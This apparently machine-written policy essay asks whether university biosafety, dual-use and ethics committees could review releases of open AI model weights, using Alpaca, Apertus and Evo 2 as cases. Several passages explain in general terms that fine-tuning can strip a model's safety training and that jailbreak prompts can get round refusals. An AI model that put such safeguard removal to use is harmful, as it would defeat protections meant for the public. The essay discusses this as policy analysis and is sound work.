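# Dual-use research oversight as a template for reviewing university AI model releases

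## What a university releases when it publishes model weights

Dual-use research oversight is the rules and committees that governments and research institutions use to check scientific work that could do serious harm as well as good. In the United States it developed around the life sciences, where a study meant to explain how a virus spreads might also help someone make the virus more dangerous. Universities now also train AI models, which can be used for good or harm, and publish many of them for anyone to download. In general, no campus body has to review a model before its release. It is an open question whether one should, and whether the committees that already review risky biology or research on people could serve as the template.

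### Running, altering and copying a model

An AI model consists of a fairly short program, which specifies a long series of multiplications and additions, and the weights, which are the numbers the program multiplies by. During training, a computer runs the program on an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over an enormous number of examples. What the trained model can do depends on its weights, but nobody can tell what it can do just by looking at them.

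Model weights take a lot of computing to produce but are easy to copy. Training the larger version of Apertus, a Swiss language model discussed below, took around 6 million hours of processor time on a national supercomputer. It has 70 billion weights, which at two bytes each come to about 140 gigabytes. That fits on a portable drive and takes a few hours to download over a decent home connection.

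Someone who has the file can run the model on their own machine or a rented one, and the developer can't see how they use it. This privacy is often why people choose open-weight models. A hospital, for example, can use one on patient records without sending the records to anybody. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, lists this confidentiality among the main benefits of open release, along with wider participation in AI research.

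Anyone who downloads the weights can also change the model by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on a smaller set of new examples. Fine-tuning can adapt the model to a new task, such as working in a neglected language or a branch of medicine, and it takes far less data, skill and computing power than training from scratch. It can also remove safeguards. When a chatbot refuses to help with a weapon, the refusal usually comes from a late round of training that adjusted the model's weights, and further training can reverse that adjustment. The NTIA notes that someone who has removed the safeguards this way can then pass the altered model on to others.

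In a hosted service, the developer keeps the weights and users send in requests over the internet. The operator can monitor use, block accounts, fix faults or shut the model down, although users can sometimes get past its safeguards with prompts or fine-tune it through the service. A developer that publishes the weights gives up these controls. Deleting the file from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, does not remove the copies people already have. One company, Mistral, released a model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which no single party controls distribution. Takedown requests may still have some effect on very large models, because most people have to run those in commercial data centres.

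The argument is for review before release because a committee that finds a problem a month afterwards can warn people and influence the next model, but can't recall the released weights. Besides approving or refusing release, a committee that reviews a model beforehand could have developers give the weights only to vetted researchers, or widen access in stages and watch what happens at each stage.

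### Three academic releases

Stanford's Alpaca is a small, early case. In March 2023 Rohan Taori and colleagues took LLaMA, a language model that Meta had shared with researchers, and fine-tuned its 7-billion-weight version on 52,000 instructions and answers they had generated with an OpenAI model. The work cost less than $600. They opened a public web demo and published the examples and training code, but held back the weights while they sought guidance from Meta. They added a content filter to the demo, watermarked its outputs, and discussed the risks in their announcement. About a week later they took the demo down, and Stanford said this was because of hosting costs and inadequate filters.

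The researchers decided both to launch the demo and to withdraw it. The withdrawal worked because the demo was a hosted service. But the examples and code stayed public, and LLaMA's weights had already leaked, so anyone with a few hundred dollars and some skill could build a near copy.

Apertus is a much bigger project, built by two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, with the national supercomputing centre. They released it in September 2025 in two sizes, with weights, training code and the scripts for rebuilding the training data. *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that it passed four million downloads in its first year, but that weaknesses on key tasks still limit its competitiveness. A new version that handles images and audio followed in July 2026 (*Apertus 1.5*, Swiss IT Magazine).

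The project team made the release decision and published its reasons. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team first ran standard safety tests, including HarmBench, a set of harmful requests in eight classes that include biological and chemical weapons. The larger Apertus model scored 31.9, where lower is safer. Meta's Llama 3.3, of the same size, scored 38.8, and EuroLLM, another fully open European model, scored 8.0. On this test, Apertus was ordinary for an open-weight model but much worse than the most careful fully open ones. The team then tested by hand for help with weapons, medical disinformation and propaganda in languages with few speakers. They saw room for improvement but no issue "that would have warranted the delay of the model release".

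Those scores mean less than they might seem to, because anyone who downloads the model can train its safeguards away. For that reason, Hernández-Cano and colleagues chose not to pursue resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals) and left that protection to whoever deploys the model. They focused instead on filtering toxic text, personal information and pages whose owners had opted out from the training data. That approach is sensible, but a test of what the released model refuses to do is a poor guide to what an altered copy would do, and none of the three filters was aimed at knowledge useful for weapons.

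Evo 2 is a biological AI model, one trained mainly on biological data. It learned to predict DNA sequences by training on 9.3 trillion letters of genetic code, and it can score the likely effect of a mutation or write new sequences. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in California, made it with collaborators at the chip company NVIDIA and at Stanford, Berkeley and other universities. It came out on 19 February 2025 with public weights, code and training data (Arc Institute, *AI can now model and design the genetic code*, 2025).

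*Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, describes a model trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes all animals and plants. The team left these genomes out to avoid releasing a tool for designing human viruses, then tested whether the exclusion had worked. The model predicted the sequences of such viruses poorly, and its scores for mutations in human virus proteins did not correlate with laboratory measurements. When the team tried to make it produce proteins from dangerous human viruses, the results were close to random. The team worked on this with outside experts, some of whom had raised concerns about the first Evo model, and the paper cites voluntary commitments that scientists in the field drew up in 2024.

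It's a better-documented safety effort than either of the other two, but Brixi and colleagues acknowledge that further training on a specific task may undo the exclusion. Anyone can download the weights, and viral genomes are in public databases.

How dangerous that is depends on what such models can do, which has been changing. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a National Academies assessment for US policymakers, found that AI tools could design simple molecules such as toxins but could not design a working virus from scratch. It added that making and testing any design in a laboratory remained a bottleneck. The finding about viruses was out of date within the year, when Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues, several of them from the Evo 2 team, reported working viruses with genomes they had designed using fine-tuned Evo models. These were bacteriophages, which infect bacteria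 and not people, so the result falls well short of a pandemic pathogen.

In all three cases the people who built the model also judged whether it was safe to publish. They may well have judged correctly. But some teams checked more thoroughly than others, and this seems to have depended on how risky they themselves thought the model was.

The most consequential safety choice for Evo 2, leaving the viruses out of the training data, came before training. A committee that first saw the project as finished weights could have refused or restricted their release, but it could have excluded the viruses only by asking for the model to be retrained. Evo 2 also had authors at several universities, a nonprofit and several companies, so it's not obvious which university's committee would have made the decision.

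### The legal position before release

None of the main AI laws and orders in the United States or the European Union requires a university to get outside approval before it publishes model weights, though their provisions differ.

The newest federal measure is the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order signed in June. It sets up a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. A classified test of hacking ability determines which models are covered, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity* notes that the order disclaims any mandatory licence or permit,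 including for publishing or releasing models, but warns that taking part may prove close to compulsory in practice.

The framework's details are hard to establish because the administration finished it in August and then kept it private, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...* (Conner, 2026) still listed the range of models it covers among the unknowns. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, describes the covered models as general-purpose ones that match or exceed today's most advanced models. Under that description, the framework covers neither Apertus nor Evo 2.

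State laws on frontier models, the largest and most capable systems, mostly don't cover universities either. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 excluded accredited colleges and universities from its definition of a large developer to the extent that they were doing academic research. Because the exemption covered only academic research, a university selling a commercial model might not have qualified. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

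California's SB 53 covers models whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations (single steps of arithmetic). Hernández-Cano and colleagues put the larger Apertus model at 6.74 × 10<sup>24</sup>, about a fifteenth of the threshold, and Brixi and colleagues estimate a third of the Apertus figure for Evo 2. Both models fall below the threshold, so an academic exemption would make no difference to them. The number of operations is also a poor guide to biological risk, since a model trained only on DNA can take relatively few operations to train and still be the one a biosecurity specialist worries about.

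The EU AI Act exempts models built and put into service solely for scientific research and development, but Apertus probably doesn't qualify because its makers also offer it for commercial use. The Act also exempts developers of general-purpose models with public weights and a free and open-source licence from keeping technical documentation and supplying it to regulators and to firms building on the model. These developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Apertus's makers designed it to comply with the Act's data provisions.

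The open-source exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Training Apertus took about two thirds of that amount, and its makers have said they want to train larger models. A university whose model exceeded the threshold would have to evaluate it, reduce serious risks and notify the European Commission, but would not need a permit.

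### Who might do the reviewing

Universities already have bodies that can delay research, and three kinds come up in this debate. An institutional biosafety committee (IBC) reviews campus laboratory work with modified organisms or genetic material. An institutional review entity (IRE), often the same committee in practice, assesses whether life sciences research could be misapplied to do serious harm. The most recent definitions of the IRE's job are in the US government's 2024 policy on dual-use research and enhanced pathogens and the July 2026 policy that replaced it. An ethics review board, which Americans call an institutional review board (IRB), reviews research on human participants.

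Opinions on using existing research review as a model for AI fall into roughly four groups. Some people would extend biosafety and dual-use review to AI models, starting with biological ones, because those committees already know the hazard. Others favor ethics committees, which review work from nearly every department and are used to weighing harm to people outside the research team. A third group doubts that a university can judge its own releases and wants an outside reviewer. A fourth opposes any required review before release, arguing that it would slow open research and catch little that is dangerous.

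## The case for extending biosafety and dual-use review to models

Extending biosafety review to AI models would not require a new kind of committee. Any American institution that does recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different sources, with support from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) must already have an institutional biosafety committee (IBC). Many of the same universities also have an institutional review entity (IRE) for dual-use questions, and any that receive federal life sciences money and lack one have until mid-January 2027 to set it up. Supporters of extension would have these committees review AI models, or at least the biological ones, before release. Whether that makes sense depends on how much of the committees' current work applies to model weights.

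### How a biosafety committee works

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another, and some worried that a modified bacterium might escape from a laboratory and make people ill. In 1974 a group of them called for a voluntary pause on the riskiest experiments, and in February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California to agree on precautions. NIH issued its first guidelines in 1976. According to the encyclopedia entry *Institutional Biosafety Committees*, these created Institutional Biohazards Committees, and the emphasis shifted from "biohazards" to "biosafety" in 1978. In 1984 the committees also began reviewing research that puts new genes into people, which is a precedent for expanding their role.

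NIH's current guidelines (2024) require an institutional biosafety committee (IBC) to have at least five members who between them understand the technology and can judge risks to public health and the environment. At least two must have no other connection with the institution and must represent the surrounding community, as a local public health official would. If the university works with the more dangerous organisms, its biological safety officer must also be a member. Members can't help review a project that they work on or have a direct financial interest in, except to answer the committee's questions. Since June 2025, universities have also had to post the minutes of IBC meetings on a public website, according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*.

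Alpaca, Apertus and Evo 2 were released to the public without any review like this. Even an institutional biosafety committee (IBC) that knew little about AI would have involved two people from outside the institution and left a public record.

A scientist who wants to put a new gene into a disease-causing bacterium first files a registration document with the institution's biosafety committee. It lists the source of the DNA, the inserted sequence, the host and carrier, the protein the lab hopes to produce, and the containment conditions. The committee independently assesses what containment the work needs, reviews the facilities and staff training, and has to approve the project before it begins. It also reviews the work periodically. The institution must report serious problems, accidents and rule violations to NIH within 30 days.

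The guidelines sort experiments by risk into six tiers of review. The top tier covers deliberately transferring drug resistance to a microbe that isn't known to acquire it naturally, where this could make a disease harder to control. These experiments need approval from both the NIH director and the IBC, after at least 15 days of public comment. Cloning the genes for the most lethal toxins, such as botulinum, requires approval from the IBC and NIH's science policy office. Gene transfer into people and genetic work that uses disease-causing organisms as hosts require IBC approval. For lower-risk experiments, the lab only has to notify the IBC when it starts, and much routine work is exempt.

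The guidelines exempt DNA that is not inside an organism, cell or virus and has not been modified to get into one. Since this exempts a strand of DNA in a test tube, a DNA sequence stored on a hard drive is even further outside their scope.

The committee's main tool is containment. NIH describes four biosafety levels, each a combination of working practices, safety equipment and building design, with level 4 the strictest. It also sorts organisms into four risk groups. The biosafety level usually matches the risk group, but the committee can choose a different one. For example, dengue virus is in Risk Group 2 and a lab may grow it at level 2, but a study of how it passes between animals calls for stricter containment. Scientists can also use biological containment, engineering the carrier of a gene so that it is very unlikely to survive or spread outside the lab. With these options, an IBC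 seldom has to choose simply between allowing and forbidding an experiment, and most of its work is deciding the conditions under which the experiment can proceed.

NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), published on 19 August, contains a draft policy that would replace the guidelines and cover all biomedical research "in laboratory settings" that involves biohazards. The policy would add natural disease-causing microbes, toxins and prions (misfolded proteins that cause disease) to the genetically modified organisms already covered, but it would drop plants. Comments closed on 19 October. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes with entries up to 16 November, describes the draft as still under consideration. A final version would take effect six months after publication, so the 2024 guidelines will apply well into 2027 at least.

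The draft would change how the committees work (NIH, 2026). The full committee now has to review everything that needs approval, but under the draft, one member or a small group could approve specified low-risk work, such as research with well-characterized cell lines. A senior official would have to give NIH a written assurance that the institution will comply, and NIH would have to approve it every four years. Institutions would publicly post all their incident reports, including minor ones they would no longer have to send to NIH.

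The draft does not cover AI models. Its list of biohazards includes only physical things, and the phrase "in laboratory settings" seems to exclude a computing cluster. NIH asked for comments on "any inadvertent gaps in oversight", so someone may have proposed adding models, but nothing in the draft would support that proposal.

A university could start sending biological AI models to its IBC now, without waiting for NIH, because the current guidelines state that an IBC's responsibilities need not be limited to recombinant DNA. The draft's delegated review would be worth copying, because most academic models are harmless and one informed committee member could clear them in an afternoon.

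### The 2024 policy step by step

An IBC mainly considers whether an organism could infect a worker or escape the building, while dual-use review considers whether somebody else might use the results to do harm. The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) attempted to merge three earlier policies on dual-use review. It sorted the research that needed extra oversight into two categories. Category 1 is dual-use research of concern (DURC), meaning life sciences research whose results others could misapply to do serious harm with little or no modification. Category 2 is for pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential (PEPPs), meaning pathogens altered to be more able to cause a pandemic. Research falls into a category only if it meets all three parts of that category's test.

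| Part of the test | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | A pathogen or toxin on a list: those under the strictest federal controls, all of Risk Group 4 and most of Risk Group 3 | A pathogen likely to spread uncontrollably among people and cause moderate to severe disease or death, or one that the work may turn into such a pathogen |
| Experimental outcome | Any of nine, including greater transmissibility, virulence or toxicity, a changed host range, resistance to treatment, and escape from detection | Greater transmissibility, virulence or immune evasion in humans, or the making, use or transfer of an extinct pathogen or a known PEPP |
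| Risk assessment | The work could yield knowledge, products or technologies that others could misapply, with little or no change, to pose a significant threat | The work could lead to the development, use or transfer of a PEPP or extinct pathogen that may significantly threaten public health, health systems or national security |

An outcome counts only if it is "reasonably anticipated", meaning that scientists with relevant expertise would expect it with more than a trivial likelihood. This excludes results that are technically possible but very unlikely. An experiment to make a bird flu virus spread between mammals would probably meet both tests, which would put it in Category 2.

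While writing a grant proposal, the principal investigator, the scientist who leads the project, checks the first two parts of the test, the agent and the outcome, and tells the funding agency if the work may be in scope. The agency judges the science first. If it is considering funding the proposal, it notifies the university. The IRE then checks the investigator's assessment, carries out the third part of the test, and reports its conclusion to the agency within 30 days of its review. The agency verifies that conclusion.

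If the research is in scope, the IRE and the investigator assess its risks and benefits and draft a risk mitigation plan, which the university must send to the agency within 90 days. The plan must cover both how the scientists will run the experiments and how they will communicate the results. For Category 1, the agency decides whether the benefits justify the risks. For Category 2, it first sends everything to a department-level panel, which applies further criteria, including that no equally effective but safer method would answer the same scientific question. The agency should finish its review within another 90 days where practicable, and the experiments can't start until it has approved the plan.

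After approval, the IRE reviews the plan at least once a year. If an experiment unexpectedly falls into either category, the investigator has to stop, inform the agency and return to the IRE. A university can use its existing IBC as the IRE, adding members if necessary, or use an outside committee. It must also give investigators a way to appeal.

This process would suit AI models rather well in its timing and its rule for collaborations. Under the 2024 policy, the IRE would review a project while it was still a proposal, early enough to influence a choice like the one to keep certain viruses out of Evo 2's training data. The university that receives a grant directly is responsible for the review, even if it passes part of the grant to partners. This rule would settle whose committee decides in many academic projects, though perhaps not in one with as mixed a group of developers as Evo 2's.

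### Whether the 2024 policy was ever in force

The government issued the policy on 6 May 2024 and gave institutions a year to prepare. In January 2025, NIH published a notice on how it would apply the policy to its grants. On 5 May 2025, one day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order on the safety and security of biological research. The order paused federally funded research that makes pathogens more dangerous and gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy. The replacement took more than 14 months. It is dated 20 July 2026, and the NIH director announced it on 28 July in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

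Universities describe the interim differently. UCSF's *NIH Announces U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* says the 2024 policy established the federal framework until the new one replaced it. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln says the executive order halted the 2024 policy's implementation.

Nebraska is right about NIH-funded research. On the day the policy was due to take effect, NIH's *White House Issues Executive Order* (2025) stated that the order superseded NIH's implementation of the policy. A day later, NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) withdrew the January notice and called the 2024 policy "proposed". Schor (2025), in *EO for Improving Safety and Security of Biological Research*, told NIH's in-house scientists the same on 8 May.

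It is less clear what the other funding agencies did, since NIH's notices don't bind them. The wording of the replacement policy doesn't settle the question either. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaces the 2024 policy "including the oversight described in" the policies of 2012, 2014 and 2017. The 2024 policy was supposed to have superseded those already, so naming them again suggests that the drafters didn't want to assume it had done so.

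The 2024 policy is detailed, but unlike its predecessors, it has not been in use long enough to show that it works. Oklahoma State University's *Dual Use Research of Concern* says that the university had revised its policy and IBC form to match the 2024 policy and may have to revise them again. A university that tied its review of AI models to a federal policy would also risk having to revise that review if the policy changed.

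The 2026 policy isn't fully implemented yet either. It bars federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research, which makes a biological agent more dangerous in one of seven listed ways and could have serious consequences for society. "Potential" DGOF research, which might have one of those outcomes, can get funding only after a new federal review body recommends it. The policy gave the agencies 120 days, until 17 November, to issue guidance to universities. On 16 November, Harvard Medical School still listed potential DGOF research at NIH as paused until the agency set its own requirements.

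### Research done only on computers

Both policies have a passage on in silico research, meaning research done only on computers. Training Evo 2 was in silico research, and so was the project to design bacteriophage genomes with fine-tuned Evo models, until the team made the viruses in a laboratory.

In voluntary guidance in 2024, the U.S. Government encouraged institutions to oversee in silico research, regardless of funding source, that could produce "dual-use computational models directly enabling the design" of a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential (PEPP) or a new biological agent or toxin. Under the guidance, institutions should weigh the benefits and risks, decide whether the research should proceed and, where appropriate, plan how to share the results and datasets responsibly. The passage doesn't mention model weights, but a review of a dangerous model should reasonably cover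 the file that contains it.

The guidance was voluntary, so its legal status in 2025 hardly mattered. Universities could have followed it from the day it came out, but they risked nothing by ignoring it. The phrase "directly enabling" also left plenty of room to argue that a given model was only indirectly useful.

The corresponding passage in the 2026 policy drops the encouragement to review dual-use models without replacing it. The policy applies when a proposal includes plans to create or modify a dangerous biological agent as a result of in silico work. It doesn't prohibit purely computational research, such as building models or even using them to design new biological agents, unless an entity of concern takes part. Entities of concern are foreign institutions and people that the government will list. The White House science office is to convene a group of agencies to monitor developments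 where biology and AI meet.

Under the exception for entities of concern, a computational project with a listed partner can't receive federal funding, however harmless its model. But a team without such a partner can publish the weights of a much riskier model, which the listed institution can then download like anyone else.

Some universities might still think that the 2026 policy requires them to review these projects, because it also imposes a much broader duty. An institution that receives federal life sciences money must evaluate *all* its life sciences research against the policy's definitions. "Life sciences research" covers every discipline and method of biology, and the definition names genomics and bioinformatics, so training a model like Evo 2 at a university would surely count. The lead scientist would therefore have to evaluate the project and, in an application for federal money,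 sign a written attestation that they have done so and classified the work correctly.

Under the policy, dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research and potential DGOF research must both be research "with a biological agent". The policy defines a biological agent as a microorganism, infectious material, or a natural or synthetic component of one, that can cause harm. A file of model weights is none of these, so a scientist evaluating a model against these categories can honestly answer that it fits neither, which ends the review.

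Some of the wording points towards a broader review. Scientists classifying a project must consider "informational" and "epistemic" risks, among others, and the serious consequences in the DGOF definition could include an information hazard, meaning harm from the spread of knowledge. A cautious university could cite this language to justify reviewing a biological AI model more closely. But these passages only describe kinds of risk and harm, and don't remove the requirement for a biological agent. On the most natural reading, the duty to evaluate applies to a biological AI model only as a question on a form. It doesn't apply to Apertus at all, because training a general language model isn't life sciences research.

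Projects that combine computing with laboratory work are a partial exception. Suppose a team trains a model on virus genomes and then tests its designs in live viruses. If the laboratory work is potential DGOF research, the whole project needs a risk mitigation plan. The safeguards the policy lists for these plans include restrictions on transferring technology and sharing information, so a plan could plausibly require the team to keep the model's weights private. A team that only trains the model, and leaves the experiments to people who download it, does not face such limits.

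### The argument for extension

People who want to extend review to models base their case mainly on the potential harm. If a committee has to review an experiment that would help a virus escape immunity, they say, it seems strange that nobody has to review software that would tell any user which mutations to try.

In *AI and biosecurity* (2024), Doni Bloomfield, Jaspreet Pannu and colleagues, several of them at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a biosecurity research group, call on governments to pass laws with mandatory rules for advanced biological models. They give the example of a model that can design a harmless virus to carry a gene therapy into a patient's cells, but might also help somebody design a more dangerous virus that evades immunity from vaccines. They welcome the voluntary commitments some developers have made but don't think these are enough.

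The law Bloomfield and Pannu propose differs from review by campus committees, and the difference matters for privately funded research. The dual-use policies work through grants: a university follows the rules because it wants to keep its federal money. This gives the government some leverage over a university's privately funded projects, and under the 2026 policy universities must identify and report any that are DGOF or potential DGOF research. The government has no such leverage over a company that takes no federal money, and it acknowledges in a footnote that stopping all such research would need further action by Congress. If universities reviewed their models and companies didn't, a professor with a risky model could release it through a start-up. The proposed law could cover both universities and companies, with IBCs or IREs perhaps doing the university's part.

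The ethicists Alexei Grinbaum and Laurynas Adomaitis, in *Dual use concerns of generative AI and large language models* (2024), propose applying the DURC framework to large language models, with its criteria redefined for them. They accept that the framework has had both advantages and drawbacks in biology. They see part of its value as political, because it would make society more aware of what these systems can do. This modest claim is probably sound, since researchers who have to fill in a form about misuse will think about misuse at least once, which they might not otherwise do on a small, cheap project like Alpaca.

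There is also a practical argument, which is that the 2024 process could cover models with one change. Suppose a university lab applies for a federal grant to train a model on influenza genomes to predict which mutations will let the virus escape existing immunity, so that vaccine makers can prepare. Under the changed process, the investigator would notice that the training data come from a pathogen with pandemic potential and that "immune evasion" is one of the listed outcomes, and would flag the proposal. The IRE would then consider what a stranger could do with the finished model and work out a plan with the lab.

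The plan might require the lab to leave some strains out of the training data, to keep the weights on a university server and let vaccine researchers send queries, or to run a capability evaluation (a test of whether the model could help someone cause serious harm) after training. If the model was much better than expected, the lab would have to stop and go back to the IRE, as it would with a surprising result in a virus experiment. The agency would approve the whole plan before training began.

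Almost all of the review process already exists. The university has a committee, a conflict-of-interest rule, record keeping and a route of appeal, and the funding agency has someone who reviews the risk mitigation plan. The reviewers know what immune evasion is and why it matters, which a committee of computer scientists might not. Extending the process to models would require changing the criteria for which projects are reviewed and teaching the reviewers about models, but not building a new institution. Defining which models to review would be hard, and it is unclear whether biologists could judge them. Still, the existing process is a much more developed starting point than what AI researchers have now.

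The example also shows that the fit is best when the committee knows the subject, as it does here with influenza. If the proposal were for a chatbot that might help with fraud or computer hacking, the reviewers would have the same procedures but would lack the relevant knowledge.

### Containment and publication

The most serious objection to using institutional biosafety committees (IBCs) is that they manage physical containment, and published weights can't be contained. An IBC approves an experiment with a dangerous virus because the virus will stay in a sealed cabinet in a suitable room with trained staff. NIH writes that research under the right conditions "effectively confines the organism". If something leaks, the committee will already have an emergency plan for spills, and the lab can clean up, treat the people who were exposed and report the accident. Nobody can do the equivalent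 once the weights have been copied to thousands of hard drives.

The obvious equivalent of containment is to keep the weights on a secure server and control who can use them. This would work for some models, but it rules out an open-weight release, so a committee that relied on it could only make such a release safe by preventing it. An IBC almost never has to prevent an experiment to make it safe. A lab at biosafety level 3, for example, can still do its research and publish.

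Committees can also tighten or relax containment over time. For gene drives, which are genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population, NIH suggests that committees consider stricter containment at first and relax it as safety data come in. If the data were bad, the committee could tighten containment again. A university can open access to a model just as gradually, but it can't close that access again. A committee used to working with biosafety levels would have to adjust to making decisions it couldn't revise.

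Supporters of extension can reasonably reply that this objection describes the IBC but overlooks dual-use review, which has dealt with information from the start. In late 2011 a federal advisory board recommended that two journals omit the methods from papers on experiments that had made H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets. The viruses were secure in their laboratories, but the board worried that others could learn from the papers how to make them. It changed its mind the following March after seeing revised versions, and both papers were published in full. The first federal DURC policy dates from the same month.

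The 2024 policy reflects this concern throughout. It defines DURC as research that could provide "knowledge, information, products, or technologies" for misuse, and it requires investigators to communicate responsibly throughout a project, "not only at the point of publication". A mitigation plan can limit what researchers share. If an IRE thinks the only workable safeguard is not to publish, the policy advises it to consult the funding agency. The safeguards listed in the 2026 policy include cybersecurity and telling journals about the work before submitting a paper.

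This answers the objection in principle. Universities already have committees that can consider whether publication would be dangerous and negotiate limits on it, and a paper is no easier to recall than a set of weights. It is less certain how much their experience with papers would help with models. A committee can ask authors to leave out a few paragraphs of method and still let them publish the finding. Weights can't be edited this way because nobody knows which of a model's billions of numbers hold the dangerous part. The committee can therefore usually only allow or block the release, unless it got involved early enough to change the training data. Brixi and colleagues acknowledge about Evo 2 that further training may undo even that change.

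A model may also help an attacker more than a paper does. Someone using a paper has to understand its methods and adapt them to their own purpose. A model does some of that work, and can do it for pathogens its developers never considered. But with either one, the attacker still has to make the virus and get it to work, which the 2025 National Academies assessment counted as a bottleneck. If that remains true, a biological model's weights are more like a very good paper than a vial of virus, and dual-use review is the right part of the existing system to borrow from.

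A university that extended dual-use review to models would first have to change the entry conditions. Under both policies, reviewers can consider publication only if the project involves a biological agent. For a biological AI model, a university could write its own rule that uses the training data or the model's abilities as the trigger. This would be much harder for a general language model, because most of the classes of harmful request in the Apertus team's safety tests were unrelated to biology, and an IBC has no particular expertise in those.

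## The case for ethics review of model releases

Most university AI models have nothing to do with viruses. A computer science department might publish one that clones voices or recognizes faces. Supporters of ethics review want a committee that could review a model from any department for any kind of harm. American universities already have institutional review boards (IRBs), which review work from many departments, but federal rules exclude nearly all the harms that could follow a release from their review. Stanford created a separate body to fill this gap, and China and Germany have their own versions with very different powers.

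### How an IRB reviews a study

In 1972 the American public learned that government doctors had spent forty years watching hundreds of Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, go without treatment for syphilis. Congress responded in 1974 by passing a law requiring institutions that received federal health money for research on people to have a review board. The same law created a commission, whose 1979 Belmont Report named respect for persons, beneficence and justice as the principles for such research. Federal agencies later adopted a shared regulation, the Common Rule, to put these principles into practice.

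HHS's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), the US health department's version of that rule, requires an IRB to have at least five members with varied backgrounds, including a scientist, a nonscientist and someone with no other connection to the institution. As on a biosafety committee, a member with a conflicting interest can answer questions about a project but can't take part in reviewing it.

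The IRB has authority only over research that involves a human subject. Research means a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. A human subject is a living individual about whom the investigator gathers information through contact, such as a blood test or an interview, or whose identifiable private information, such as medical records, the investigator uses.

The board reviews riskier studies more closely. Some low-risk work is exempt, including many anonymous surveys and ordinary classroom studies. Other work can get expedited review if its risk is minimal, roughly that of daily life or a routine check-up. In expedited review, the chair or an experienced member may approve a project but not reject it. Everything else goes to a meeting of the full board. A majority of the members must attend, including a nonscientist, and a majority of those present must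 approve the study.

To approve a study, reviewers must find that its plan minimizes the risks to participants, and that the remaining risks are reasonable given the likely benefits to participants and the importance of the knowledge sought. The researchers must choose participants fairly and get their informed consent. Where appropriate, the plan must also protect privacy and provide for monitoring the data for signs of harm. People who are vulnerable to pressure, such as children and prisoners, need extra safeguards.

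An institutional review board (IRB) can approve a study, demand changes, refuse it, or suspend it once it is running. University officials can't overrule a refusal. When several American institutions collaborate on a federally funded study, they generally have to rely on a single IRB. A similar rule for AI would help with a project like Evo 2.

### Why most release harms are out of bounds

Training a model rarely involves a human subject. Evo 2 learned from published genomes, not identifiable patients. A language model like Apertus learns from web pages that contain plenty of personal information, but information anyone can read online is usually not "private" in the regulation's sense. In *ESR*, Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) report that IRBs such as Stanford's consider studies of algorithms, rather than of human behavior, outside their remit. Most AI research therefore proceeds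 without IRB review.

Section 46.111(a)(2) of the regulation, reproduced in East Carolina University's *Criteria for IRB Approval*, also limits the review of AI projects that do reach an IRB. A board weighing risks and benefits "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". The regulation's example is effects on public policy.

Suppose a university wants to know whether its new chatbot could help a novice do dangerous laboratory work, and recruits students to try a harmless equivalent. The IRB would check that the students had consented, were safe and could drop out. But if the students did alarmingly well, the IRB would have no role in deciding whether the university should publish the model's weights, even though the result should inform that decision.

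Deleting the sentence about long-range effects would not be enough to bring model releases within an IRB's job. The government would also have to change whose risks count and which projects need review. The same provision has the board compare benefits with risks *to subjects*, and a pensioner who loses money to a scammer using a downloaded model was never a subject of the study. That limit would apply even if the sentence about long-range effects did not cover releases, since a set of weights is arguably a product and not "knowledge", and somebody could misuse it the day after release.

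An IRB can still consider a few of the harms a model release might cause. If a medical school trains a model on identifiable patient records, the board can ask whether the model has memorized any of them, because a stranger who extracted a record from the weights would be harming a research subject. The board could not consider the risk that an insurer might use the same model to find excuses to refuse claims, because that would mostly harm people who are not research subjects.

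Rothstein, Zimmerer and colleagues write in *International scope of biomedical research ethics review* (2024) that the rule's stated purpose is to stop distant risks from blocking useful research. They add that it may protect participants, since a board that could count distant benefits to society might accept more danger to them. Both are reasonable justifications for a committee whose job is to protect research subjects.

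Rothstein and colleagues compared ethics review of biomedical research in 22 countries and found that committees must consider the implications for society in eight of them and may do so in 13. Only the United States forbids it. However, these committees review research on human participants, so a model trained on DNA or web text might not come before them either. Rothstein and colleagues add that in most countries nobody knows how often committees consider these issues or whether doing so changes the research. They doubt that American IRBs would be the best choice for this work even if the prohibition were lifted, since many members lack the expertise and the extra work could be a substantial burden.

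### What an ethics-style committee could add

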